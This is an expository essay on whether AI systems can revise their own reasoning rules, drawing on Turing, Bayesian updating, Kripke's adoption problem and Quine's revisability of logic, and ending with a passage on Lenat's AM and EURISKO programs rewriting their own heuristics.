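# Can an AI system revise its own reasoning rules?

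## Changing a belief, changing a method and changing a rule of inference

In artificial intelligence, self-revision means that a system changes its own framework, which consists of the rules of inference, the range of hypotheses and the standards it uses to reach and judge conclusions. Ordinary learning usually doesn't change this framework. A spam filter that sees more mail changes its estimate of how likely a given message is to be spam, but it still weighs the words by the method its programmers gave it. For more than forty years, researchers have been building programs that rewrite parts of themselves. They still disagree about whether any of those programs changed how it reasons, partly because "the rules a system reasons by" can mean several things.

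In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, since programming an adult mind directly would take too long. He then questioned his own proposal by asking how learning could change the machine's rules of operation. Those rules should completely describe how the machine will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they should never change.

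Turing argues that learning doesn't change the rules that fully describe how a machine operates. The rules it changes are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he draws a parallel with the United States Constitution.

Turing's description of a digital computer shows how one machine can have both rules that change and rules that stay fixed. A store holds information, an executive unit carries out operations such as addition, and a control ensures that the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The instructions are in the store with the data, so a program can overwrite an instruction just as it can overwrite a number. The control, however, is part of how engineers built the machine. Another of Turing's examples illustrates the same difference, though he uses it to explain loops. A mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every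 morning can pin up a notice in the hall, telling him to ask about her shoes and to destroy the notice once he has them. When Tommy brings the shoes home, he no longer has the rule about calling at the cobbler's, but he still has the habit of obeying notices.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing distinguishes rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are the laws of nature as they apply to a body. Turing was answering a different objection, but the distinction resolves most of the puzzle, because a machine's rules of conduct can change while its laws of behaviour stay the same. It does not settle how deep among the rules of conduct a change can reach, or whether some layer always stays fixed.

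### One coin and four kinds of change

Suppose a reasoner has a coin and two hypotheses about it: the coin is fair, or it is weighted to land heads 80% of the time. The reasoner starts at even odds and learns by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

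The coin lands heads three times. A fair coin does that with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, and the weighted coin with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Since the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the weighted one now has a probability of 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), about 0.80. This is belief updating, in which the reasoner becomes more confident in a claim without changing its method.

Language models do something close to this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put runs of biased coin flips into the models' prompts and compared the results with what Bayes' rule requires. The models often began by expecting one side more than the other. Given enough flips, they updated broadly as the rule prescribes, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the starting expectations. *BayesBench* (2026) reports more mixed results.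 The models in this test saw up to 100 flips, one per turn, and had to predict the next one. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to even odds, and larger ones often became almost certain when the Bayesian answer was far from certain. Some of that overconfidence may come from the wording of the task, since the best way to guess single flips of a coin that lands heads three times in four is to say heads every time. In both experiments the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds, stayed the same throughout.

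If the reasoner returns to even odds for a new coin, ten tosses might alternate perfectly, starting with heads. That exact sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, if the coin is fair, and 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, about 0.00010, if it is weighted. The reasoner would then be about 90% sure that the coin is fair. Its arithmetic is correct, but "it alternates" is not among its hypotheses, and "fair" fits the tosses better than "weighted".

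A longer list of possible biases would not help predict alternating tosses. The reference calculation in *BayesBench* allows every bias from 0 to 1, treats them all as equally likely at the start, and estimates the chance of heads as (1 + heads so far) / (2 + tosses so far). After ten alternating tosses, the estimate is 6/12, or one half, though most people watching would predict without hesitation that the next toss would continue the pattern.

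The reasoner needs a new hypothesis. Had it started with 1% confidence in "the sides alternate, and the first toss could be either", the same ten tosses would have raised that to about 90%. But Bayes' rule only multiplies the probabilities a reasoner already has, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Adding a hypothesis is therefore a different kind of change from updating a belief, even though Bayes' rule stays the same.

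Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all five come up positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. She reasonably starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, but standard Bayesianism has no step for adding that new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, roughly "none of the above", from which a new theory can take its share of the probability, and a second update rule that keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses the same. (The coin example fits this rule: after "it alternates" joins the list, "fair" is still about nine times as probable as "weighted".) Their rule adjusts the probabilities only after someone has thought of the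 new theory.

An ideal reasoner could rely on ordinary updating alone if it listed every hypothesis at the outset, but the list would have to include scientific theories that nobody has developed yet. Wenmackers and Romeijn see no clear way to specify such a list in advance. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) similarly argues that Bayesian inference, as a model of intelligence, describes belief revision well, but usually over hypotheses that someone else has specified.

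Replacing Bayes' rule goes further and changes a rule of inference, which determines what conclusions a reasoner may draw from given premises. Bayes' rule does this for degrees of belief. Suppose a reasoner with the two original hypotheses and the three heads has come to distrust strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, three heads multiply the odds on the weighted coin by about 4.1. The reasoner switches to a rule that uses the square root of that factor, about 2.0, and finishes 67% sure instead of 80%. The evidence, hypotheses and starting odds are the same as before, so the different conclusion comes from the new rule.

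Is the square-root rule worse? Bayes' rule cannot settle this without begging the question, so the standard has to come from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a popular one, the Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The square-root reasoner is open to a bookmaker who knows its habits:

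- Before the tosses it will pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin is weighted, provided it gets its money back unless the first three tosses are all heads.
- It will also pay $3 for a ticket worth $10 if the first three tosses are heads, because it puts the chance of that at about 32%.
- If the three heads come up, it is only 67% sure that the coin is weighted, so it will sell the first ticket back for $67.

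If three heads come up, the reasoner loses $13 on the first ticket and gains $7 on the second, for a net loss of $6. Any other result costs it $3, so it loses money either way. Some people find this argument unconvincing because a sure loss of money seems more like a practical problem than a fault in one's beliefs. Philosophers who want a standard that doesn't depend on practical consequences score a reasoner by how close its probabilities are to the truth, and some of them defend Bayes' rule on that ground too.

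Changing a heuristic, a rule of thumb for what to try next, is more modest. It affects how quickly and how often a reasoner succeeds, but not which conclusions are valid. The coin reasoner might count the heads and tails first instead of multiplying toss by toss, and it would reach the same 80% sooner. Turing drew this distinction in 1950. A reasoner has many permitted steps to choose from at each stage of a logical argument, and he held that the choice separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not a sound one from a fallacious one. His examples of heuristics include using a particular form of syllogism whenever Socrates is mentioned, and never using a method once another has proved quicker. He thought that people in authority might supply some heuristics and that the machine might produce others itself by scientific induction, so he had already described a machine that revises its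 own heuristics.

The line between changing a method and changing a rule of inference is not perfectly clean, as Turing's own paper shows. He imagines a machine whose logic has no hierarchy of types, the restriction on classes of classes that logicians introduced to block certain paradoxes. Such a machine could reason its way into nonsense. Turing thought it could avoid this by obeying an instruction never to use a class unless it falls within one that its teacher has mentioned, much as people live near unfenced cliffs without falling off. The machine's logic would still permit the bad step, but the machine would never take it, so an outside observer can mistake a good enough heuristic for a better logic.

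### Why a rule is not one more premise

Lewis Carroll's 1895 story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* illustrates why writing down a new rule of inference and believing it is not enough to acquire it.

Achilles has two premises from Euclid. Premise A is that if two things both equal a third, they equal one another. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third thing. He wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that these two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts A and B but has not yet accepted that Z follows from them, so Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But the Tortoise has to accept Z only if Z follows from A, B and C, so Achilles must add that claim as D, and then another as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise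 reckons that they have written down a thousand and one steps and have several million to go.

Everything the Tortoise grants becomes another premise, and accepting premises, however many, is not the same as drawing the conclusion. This is true even if we call the new premise a rule. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, imagines offering the Tortoise the rule "From A and B infer Z". The Tortoise will accept the rule and still refuse Z, because he lacks a disposition to infer, and agreeing to a sentence does not give him one. The philosopher Saul Kripke later pressed this point against the idea that people can choose their logic. Likewise, if we add a statement of the square-root rule to the coin reasoner's beliefs and change nothing else, it will keep updating by Bayes' rule.

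A machine's builders can get round this problem in a way that Achilles could not. Turing's child machine stores sentences, some of which are imperatives, and he stipulates that the machine carries out an imperative as soon as it counts as "well established". If a teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with another stored sentence, "Everything that teacher says is true", and derives the imperative "Do your homework now". It then starts the homework, because its engineers built it to act on well-established imperatives. The machine also needs some power of inference to combine the two sentences, and a third stored sentence cannot supply it. So when a machine acquires a new rule, it matters whether the rule is stored as another sentence or becomes part of the machinery that acts on stored sentences.

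### What follows, and what to believe

Harman was arguing against more than the Tortoise. He thought philosophers had confused logic with reasoning. A logic settles what follows from what, while reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can mean dropping some as well as adding others. Modus ponens, the principle that q follows from p together with "if p then q", has no exceptions. But someone who believes p and "if p then q" should not always go on to believe q. Suppose she believes that a coin is fair, and that if it is fair it will not land heads fifty times in a row. After watching it land heads fifty times, she should give up one of those beliefs. Even when q is harmless, there may be no point in believing it, since any belief has endless trivial consequences and memory is limited. Harman even allows that a sensible person's beliefs will be inconsistent, because she ought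 to believe that at least one of them is false.

Many philosophers have tried to repair the connection between logic and reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* surveys their "bridge principles", which link facts about what follows from what to norms about what to believe. Harman's objections defeat the crudest principle, that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Hartry Field proposes a more careful one, that a person who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. She can drop a premise instead of accepting the conclusion, and she does not have to work out consequences she has never considered. Harman was unsure whether any such repair would work, but he admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning.

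His distinction makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has changed its logic. Suppose a program used to conclude q from p and "if p then q", but no longer does. The cause may be a new logic, lower confidence in p, or a new policy about which conclusions are worth storing.

The standard theory of belief revision avoids the problem by keeping the logic fixed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the details. A belief state is a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it, or K = Cn(K), where Cn is the operator that collects logical consequences. An agent can expand K by adding a sentence, contract K by removing one, or revise K by adding a sentence and removing whatever contradicts it. To revise by p, the agent first contracts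 by not-p and then expands by p. All of these operations use Cn and none of them changes it, so an agent could abandon all its beliefs about coins and still reason by the same rules. If it tries to contract by a logical truth such as "heads or not heads", K stays the same.

### Four questions

A claim that a machine has revised its own reasoning could mean that it changed a belief, a method or a rule of inference. It helps to ask what changed, what could not change, what proposed the change and what evaluated it.

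When a system revises itself, it might change a degree of belief, a heuristic, the range of hypotheses or a rule of inference. The fixed layer is the part of the system that none of its own changes can reach. In Turing's computer, this layer includes the control.

Proposing a change and judging it are often separate jobs. The evaluator is whatever decides whether to keep a proposed change. Turing compared making a child machine to evolution, with changes in the machine as mutation and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also think up a mutation to cure it, and then the human does both jobs. When a machine finds heuristics by induction, the machine proposes them, and the record of which method ran faster determines whether they are kept.

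Cao and Yang argue that present AI has two main shortcomings, which they call the vocabulary gap and the verifier gap. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts rather than recombining old ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value may only show later, in problems that nobody could state without it. They conclude that no current general AI system clearly closes both gaps. They argue for this classification from how the systems work, and it depends on where they draw the lines between levels.

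The alternating coin shows why the last two questions matter. If a programmer notices the pattern and adds the missing hypothesis, the reasoner has a new framework but had no part in the change. The programmer could instead give the reasoner a routine that detects when all its hypotheses are predicting badly, creates a new one, and keeps it if the predictions improve. The reasoner would then propose the change itself, but the evaluator would still be a prediction score that the programmer chose and the reasoner cannot alter.

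## A thinker who is told a rule of logic he does not use

Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers him but never draws the conclusion. In 1974 Saul Kripke built on that story to attack the popular view that people can revise logic for the same sorts of reasons they revise physics. If Kripke was right, nobody can acquire certain rules of inference just by coming to believe in them.

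### Giving up a law of logic because of physics

The view goes back to W. V. O. Quine's 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Quine pictured our beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, we have to change something in the web, but we have some choice about what. Suppose someone believes all swans are white, predicts the next swan will be white, and then sees a black one. She would normally give up the generalisation. She could also decide she was hallucinating, or in principle even blame the logical step from "all swans" to "this swan". Quine held that "no statement is immune to revision". His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or has a true negation. He saw no difference in principle between that change and the replacement of Newton's physics by Einstein's.

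Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, separate two claims in this view. The first is that logical laws are supported only by the success of the theories that use them, and the second is that evidence can give us a reason to reject any logical law. The second claim matters more here because it implies that no rule of inference is permanently fixed.

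Hilary Putnam worked out a detailed example in 1968. He proposed to give up the distributive law, which makes these two statements equivalent:

P and (Q or R)

(P and Q) or (P and R)

In everyday cases the distributive law looks trivial. If Anna is at home and is either reading or asleep, then either she is at home and reading or she is at home and asleep. In quantum mechanics the law seems to fail. When physicists measure an electron's spin along a vertical axis, they always find "up" or "down", and along a horizontal axis they always find "left" or "right". But no electron state has a definite value for both. Take an electron whose horizontal spin is right. It seems true that its spin is right and that its vertical spin is up or down. The distributive law then implies that its spin is either right and up or right and down, but quantum mechanics allows neither combination.

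A diagram shows how the distributive law fails in quantum logic. "Up" is a horizontal line, "down" is a vertical line that crosses it, and "right" is a diagonal through the same point. Joining two claims with "and" gives the region they share, and joining them with "or" gives the smallest flat region that contains both. "Up or down" is therefore the whole plane, and since the diagonal lies inside the plane, "right and (up or down)" is the diagonal. But the diagonal meets each of the other two lines only at the crossing point, which represents a claim that cannot be true. "(Right and up) or (right and down)" is therefore just that point, whereas the distributive law requires it to be the whole diagonal.

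Someone who keeps the distributive law has to explain the electron another way, perhaps by denying that it has any vertical spin until it is measured. Putnam thought it better to change the logic. Boghossian and Wright read him as wanting to drop the law only for statements subject to quantum indeterminacy. They also doubt that anyone can really think with an "or" that behaves as the diagram requires. If no one can, the new logic is a piece of mathematics and not something to reason with.

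### Harry and the raven

Putnam's proposal assumes that a person who has concluded that a logic is correct can start using it. Graham Priest defends this assumption by distinguishing *logica docens*, the logic we theorise about and teach, from *logica utens*, the logic we use when we reason. He thinks we should find the best theory and then change our practice to match it. "How else could one be rational about the matter?" he asks. In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) divide this process into two steps, in which a reasoner rationally identifies the correct logic and then begins to use it solely because of that result.

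Kripke accepted that a reasoner can identify the correct logic, but argued that identifying it is not always enough to make her use it. He presented the argument in a Princeton seminar and a Pittsburgh lecture, but the lecture was not published for almost fifty years. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, reconstructed the argument in her 2015 doctoral dissertation and named it the adoption problem. Adopting a rule here means coming to reason by it because one has accepted it.

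In Padró's version, Harry is reasonable and eager to cooperate but has never used universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from a statement about all things of a kind to a statement about one of them. In Kripke's example, someone like Harry believes that all ravens are black. A teacher shows him a closed box, tells him it contains a raven, and asks whether the raven is black. He doesn't know. The teacher then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He trusts the teacher and accepts this new principle, but when the teacher asks about the raven again, he still doesn't know.

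To use the principle, he would have to reason like this:

1. All universal statements imply their instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "All ravens are black" implies its instances.

The move to line 3 has the same form as the move from "All ravens are black" and "This is a raven" to "This is black". Both apply a general statement to one case, which Harry cannot do. A further premise would only give him another general statement that he couldn't apply. If he could already make the move, he would not need the principle. Harry therefore either cannot adopt this rule or does not need to.

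Kripke argued that a mathematician can assume unfamiliar geometric axioms and find out what follows from them, but cannot treat the laws of logic in the same way, because "you need logic in order to draw these consequences".

The argument allows for other ways of acquiring a rule. Hardly anyone learns universal instantiation by hearing somebody state it. People are born with it or pick it up from those around them, and a drug or a blow to the head could conceivably have the same effect. None of this is adoption, because the person does not acquire the rule by accepting it. Fairbank and Hlobil report that if someone suggested Harry's new belief could simply cause him to see that the raven must be black, defenders of the argument would ask how this differs from taking a pill. The claim is that no chain of reasoning that uses only the rules Harry has leads from what he accepts to the conclusion.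 It is not a psychological prediction about people like him.

A more troubling objection is that Harry may be impossible, because someone who never moves from "all" to an instance may not understand the word "all". Boghossian and Wright think he might partly understand it, since he could look at a tray and correctly report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers. Birman replies that the objection only shifts the problem, since Harry would now have to acquire the meaning of "all". The objection is also awkward for Quine's followers. If different rules give logical words different meanings, two logicians who seem to disagree about "all" or "not" may only mean different things by the word. Timothy Williamson argues that this conclusion overlooks how a community fixes the meanings of its words, and that classical and non-classical logicians genuinely disagree.

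### Why these rules and not others

Modus ponens, which takes us from p and "if p then q" to q, raises the same difficulty. Consider a thinker who uses universal instantiation but has never used modus ponens. A teacher tells her that for any p and q, if she has p and "if p then q", she may infer q. She can use universal instantiation to derive "If I have 'It is raining' and 'If it is raining, the street is wet', I may infer 'The street is wet'." She does have both statements, but she needs modus ponens to conclude that she may make the inference, because that step goes from an "if" statement and its first half to its second half.

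The two rules are special because every rule of inference is both general and conditional. It is general because it covers every set of premises of a certain form, and conditional because it permits a conclusion if one has those premises. Anyone who works from a statement of a rule must therefore apply a general statement to a particular case, and then, given the first half of the resulting conditional, infer the second.

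Most rules do not raise this problem. Suppose a woman uses both universal instantiation and modus ponens but has never learned to eliminate alternatives. She accepts that for any two statements, if at least one is true and the first is false, then the second is true. She knows that her keys are in her coat or in the car, and that they are not in her coat. She applies the general statement to this case by universal instantiation, then concludes by modus ponens that her keys are in the car. The rules she already had led her to the same conclusion that the new rule would have.

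According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Suki Finn holds that universal instantiation and modus ponens are the only rules nobody can adopt. Others would add adjunction, which takes us from p and q separately to "p and q", because using a rule with several premises requires us to put them together. *Adopting an Inference Rule* (Nava 2025) lists six, adding to these three the step from a sentence to the claim that the sentence is true, the reverse step, and an ability to handle descriptions of sentences, such as "the negation of 'It is raining'".

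### Most revisions of logic take a rule away

Harry needs to adopt a rule, but Putnam, like most people who want to change logic, wanted to drop one. Intuitionists, who tie mathematical truth to proof, do not accept the law of excluded middle. Defenders of the Logic of Paradox, which allows some statements to be both true and false, reject modus ponens. Even if nobody can adopt a certain rule, people who already use it may still be able to drop it, so one can accept all of Kripke's conclusions about Harry and still hold that logic is open to revision.

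Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) go further in *How to Adopt a Logic*, arguing that Kripke's regress does not arise for the rules at stake in significant revisions of logic. A thinker does need some basic reasoning skills before she can adopt anything, but they think Quine could happily admit this. Someone who speaks a language can already put new words into a familiar sentence pattern and reason from a condition to what depends on it. On their account, these skills are all she needs to adopt a formal rule, including modus ponens. If they are right, no actual speaker shares Harry's predicament.

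This is a good defence of Putnam, since nobody needs the distributive law to understand or apply the instruction to stop using it for electrons. It does less for Quine's claim that no statement is immune to revision, because dropping a rule can also require logic. Boghossian and Wright imagine Harry as an adult who now reasons normally with both universal instantiation and modus ponens. His scientific theory keeps running into trouble, and he comes to believe that the trouble will go away if he stops using modus ponens altogether. To act on that belief, he must apply it to the inference in front of him and use modus ponens to conclude that he should not use modus ponens there. His reason for abandoning the rule can therefore guide him only if he keeps using it.

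A partial restriction avoids this difficulty but doesn't get rid of the rule entirely. Suppose Harry decides to use modus ponens only when p meets some condition C. His new rule permits him to infer q whenever he has p and "if p then q", and p meets C. That rule is as general and as conditional as the old one, and applying it still takes instantiation and detachment. Boghossian and Wright conclude that instantiation and detachment must survive in some form, however often people restrict them.

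They also question whether evidence could ever count against such basic rules. Suppose a scientist uses a theory and a rule R to predict the result of an experiment, the prediction fails, and she suspects R. To have a case against R, she needs to be confident that the theory and R together yield the false prediction, and establishing that takes reasoning. If this reasoning also depends on R, she loses her case against R if she gives R up. She then can't trust the derivation enough to blame R rather than the theory or the experiment, even if a rule with such consequences is in trouble anyway. The difficulty affects only rules she can't do without when working out what follows from what, so it doesn't protect every law of logic from the evidence.

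### Following a rule without inferring from it

Boghossian and Wright reject Quine's view in its full generality, but they do not think Kripke's original argument defeats it. They think a defender of Quine could resist two of the argument's assumptions.

One assumption is that following a rule always means inferring from a statement of it what to do. This leads to Carroll's regress. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves a further inference, nobody could ever complete an inference. People also seem able to follow rules more directly. A tennis player might decide before a match to run to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second. During play, he can do this without deducing each time what the plan requires. Perhaps Harry could act on universal instantiation in the same way.

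Kripke's argument also assumes that Harry must have the disposition to instantiate before he hears the rule. Boghossian and Wright ask why he couldn't acquire it on hearing the rule. When he hears the teacher's statement, Harry might become able to apply it to ravens and to itself at the same moment.

They then replace Kripke's argument with their own, which depends on what Harry understands. Any adequate statement of universal instantiation will contain "all" or an equivalent such as "any" or "each", and Harry can only interpret that word as he already does. If his understanding of "all" does not include moving to instances, the teacher's statement cannot convey that he should start. If it does, he is only discovering something he was already committed to, like someone who notices for the first time that if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, Anna must be taller than Carla.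 Adoption is again either unnecessary or impossible, but this conclusion no longer depends on how rules guide people.

Boghossian and Wright apply this to every logical word that one can't explain without using it, which they think could include all the standard ones. Nava objects that the list is much shorter. For example, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction concerns "not", but one can state it without using "not": if a sentence and its negation are both true, any sentence is true. He thinks only "all", "if" and "and" raise the problem, because those are the words that statements of rules have to use.

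### Learning a rule as one learns a chess move

Another group of replies treats inference as a skill. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, distinguish accepting a principle from coming to be governed by a rule, much as knowing how a bicycle works differs from being able to ride one. Harry needs a coach who tells him what to infer and when, until he can do it alone. Williamson likewise holds that our dispositions to infer respond to evidence, though we cannot change them at will.

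This is a plausible account of how people change their reasoning, and it may give Quine all he wanted. If someone has good grounds for accepting a new logic and then trains herself to use it, the change seems rational even if the training is only drill. But Kripke asked whether accepting a rule could change how someone reasons. With a coach, practice and correction produce much of the change, so the reply relies on a looser notion of rational change.

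In a 2025 paper in *Mind*, Nava tries to combine practice with guidance by the rule itself. He describes Irene, who is learning chess and has memorised a statement of how the knight moves. Her knight is on b3, and she wonders whether it can go to c5. She recalls that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one square to the side, sees that c5 is unoccupied and lies two up and one to the right, and concludes that the move is legal. An experienced player just sees that it is legal. After enough repetitions Irene will see this too, and she uses the knight rule only from that point on. Until then she reaches the same results less directly, by reasoning from the memorised statement with the rules of inference she already has.

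Nava defines adoption as a process with three stages. Before it, the learner cannot reliably get from the rule's premises to its conclusions. During it, she can get there by inferring from a statement of the rule, but not yet in one step. After it, she can do it in one step. Carroll's regress doesn't arise, because she infers from the statement only while she is unable to use the rule. The definition also excludes a man in another of Nava's examples, who gains a rule by taking a pill that alters his brain chemistry. He doesn't count because the rule did not guide him, and this would be true even if the pill had displayed the rule to him as it worked.

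Can someone learn modus ponens in this way? Nava argues that she can if she already has part of it. There are real disputes about parts of modus ponens, and Vann McGee published the best-known example in 1985. Before the American election of 1980, Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. Consider this argument:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
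- A Republican will win.
- So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Both premises looked true and the conclusion looked false, since Carter was much the likeliest winner if Reagan lost. One response is to restrict modus ponens to conditionals that have no further conditional inside them. Suppose Irene reasons by this restricted rule and later decides that McGee was wrong. She accepts the full rule, that for any two sentences, if the first is true, and the conditional leading from the first to the second is true, then the second is true. Applying this to the election, she gets:

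If "A Republican will win" is true, and "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true, then "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true.

This looks even more complicated than the original, but the embedded conditionals are now inside quotation marks. Irene is reasoning about those sentences, and the conditional she has to use connects one claim about truth with another, so her restricted rule covers it. She concludes that "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true, and therefore that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Once she has worked through enough examples like this, she can draw the conclusion directly.

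The same approach answers part of Boghossian and Wright's argument from meaning. Irene's "if" does not yet permit the inferences she wants to learn, but the rest of the statement and her other rules supply what it lacks. Nava also describes how to restrict a rule. The reasoner keeps using it, checks each use against the restriction, and withdraws the conclusion if the restriction rules out that use. Eventually the habit fades. She may use the unrestricted rule in the meantime, as long as her checking doesn't rely on the inferences she is trying to give up.

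Nava argues against the claim that some form of each rule must always remain, pointing out that learning takes only a finite number of examples. A learner needs a reasonably large and varied set of modus ponens inferences, but no particular general version of the rule, because any version sufficient for learning could be narrower and still be sufficient.

Harry is no better off, however, because he has no instances of universal instantiation to practise with. Nava accepts that an argument like Kripke's still works against a thinker who completely lacks a basic rule, but replies that no serious proposal in logic asks anyone to give one up completely. Practice may also fail in less extreme cases. A defender of the Logic of Paradox might use modus ponens except with paradoxical sentences such as "This sentence is false". To regain the full rule, she would have to practise on those sentences,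 but claims about their truth may themselves be paradoxical, in which case her restricted rule would not cover them. She could practise on ordinary sentences and hope that the habit spreads. Nava regards it as an empirical question whether it would.

Kripke's argument therefore succeeds against Harry but not against everyone who wants to change a basic rule. A reasoner who already has enough of the rule can narrow it, or extend it using a statement as a guide, but one who has none of it must acquire it some other way.

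### Writing the rule into a machine

Harry's teacher can reach his reasoning only through his beliefs, but a programmer can also change a machine's reasoning procedures directly. Suppose a theorem-proving program stores sentences and has built-in procedures for reasoning with "and" and "or", but none for "all". If the programmer adds "Every universal statement implies its instances" to the stored sentences, the program still cannot use the rule, just as Harry cannot. If she instead adds a few lines of code that replace a variable with the name of a particular thing, the program can infer instances immediately. A language model given a new logic in its prompt is closer to Harry in one respect, since it receives the rule as text and its weights stay the same.

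Adding code to the program resembles the pill in Nava's example, and it isn't adoption. But Kripke's argument concerns change through acceptance, so it doesn't rule out a program that writes that code itself. Such a program could change its rules of inference without reasoning from a statement of a rule to its use. Whether the change was rational would depend on why the program made it and on what evaluated it.

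A designer might also give the program a compiler that turns any rule it accepts into a working procedure. The program would then begin to use a rule because it had accepted it, which Harry couldn't do. But the compiler has to apply a general pattern to particular sentences and act when the conditions hold, as a human reasoner does by using universal instantiation and modus ponens. The designer has to build both abilities into the compiler in advance, and if the program cannot alter its compiler, they belong to its fixed layer.

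Harry ends up with one new belief and the same rules of inference, and accepting universal instantiation could not have given him the ability to use it. The teacher proposed the change and Harry evaluated it. He judged the principle to be true, but his judgment had no effect on how he reasoned.

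## EURISKO, an early program that rewrote its own heuristics

A program can use a new rule as soon as it has written the code for it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built an early program called EURISKO that revised its own heuristics in this way. It stored them as data, so it could apply them to one another and keep the versions that worked best. EURISKO clearly changed how it searched for ideas, but it is less clear whether it changed how it reasoned, or how much it would have achieved without Lenat.

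### Finding mathematics by altering programs

EURISKO grew out of AM, a 1976 program that explored elementary mathematics. AM started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics. The heuristics proposed tasks and gave reasons for them, and AM worked through the tasks in order of priority. It worked from examples and recorded the patterns it found as conjectures. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

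AM defined each concept by a short program in Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. To get a new concept, AM altered one of these programs and looked at what the new version picked out. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of set equality. AM had a procedure for checking whether two sets have the same members:

1. Take an item from the first set.
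2. Check that it is also in the second set.
3. Remove it from both, and start again.

AM, the program that preceded EURISKO, tested whether two sets were equal by removing an item from one, removing the same item from the other, and repeating. If both sets ran out together, they were equal. Randomly chosen sets almost never passed, and AM had a heuristic for loosening any test that hardly anything passes. AM dropped the requirement that the items match and removed any item from each set. The old test rejects {a, b} and {c, d} because a is not in the second set, but the new one removes two items from each and finds both sets empty. The new test checks whether two sets are the same size, and it led AM to the concept of number.

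This worked less well as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, because random changes to code that long rarely produce anything meaningful. AM also could not judge which of its discoveries mattered. It found both the unique factorisation of numbers into primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but could not determine that the first would be more important. Lenat concluded that AM needed new heuristics for the new subjects it was entering, but it could not create them.

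### Heuristics as data

Lenat first tried treating heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. The results were terrible. He had written each heuristic as two blocks of Lisp, an "if" part and a "then" part, and some blocks were more than a page long. Random changes nearly always broke them.

Lenat's solution was to divide each heuristic into many small labelled fields, called slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the heuristic could be relevant, another a slower, more careful test, and another the conjectures to make if it applied. He reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and that small changes then began to produce useful heuristics.

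EURISKO stored mathematical concepts, ship designs and heuristics in the same format, so a heuristic that worked on one kind could often work on the others. It gave each item a score from 0 to 1000, called Worth. In a war game, for example, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because simulated ships that relied on them kept losing to ships with thick armour.

In one documented case, a heuristic that Lenat numbered R26 rewrote itself. R26 looks for a concept in which a usually dull slot is more interesting than a comparable slot that usually matters more. It then creates a similar concept with the interesting content in the more important slot. For example, among whole numbers above 1, those that are not composite are more interesting than the composite numbers, such as 4, 6 and 9, so R26 creates a concept whose examples are the non-composite numbers, or primes.

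EURISKO applied its heuristic R26 to R26 itself. R26 had one slot for judging whether it might be relevant and another for judging whether there was enough time to run it. Time is usually a minor consideration, but R26 tended to set off a great deal of work, so EURISKO created a specialised version, R26′, whose relevance test also checked that plenty of computing time was available. R26′ proved more useful and gained Worth while R26 lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived R26.

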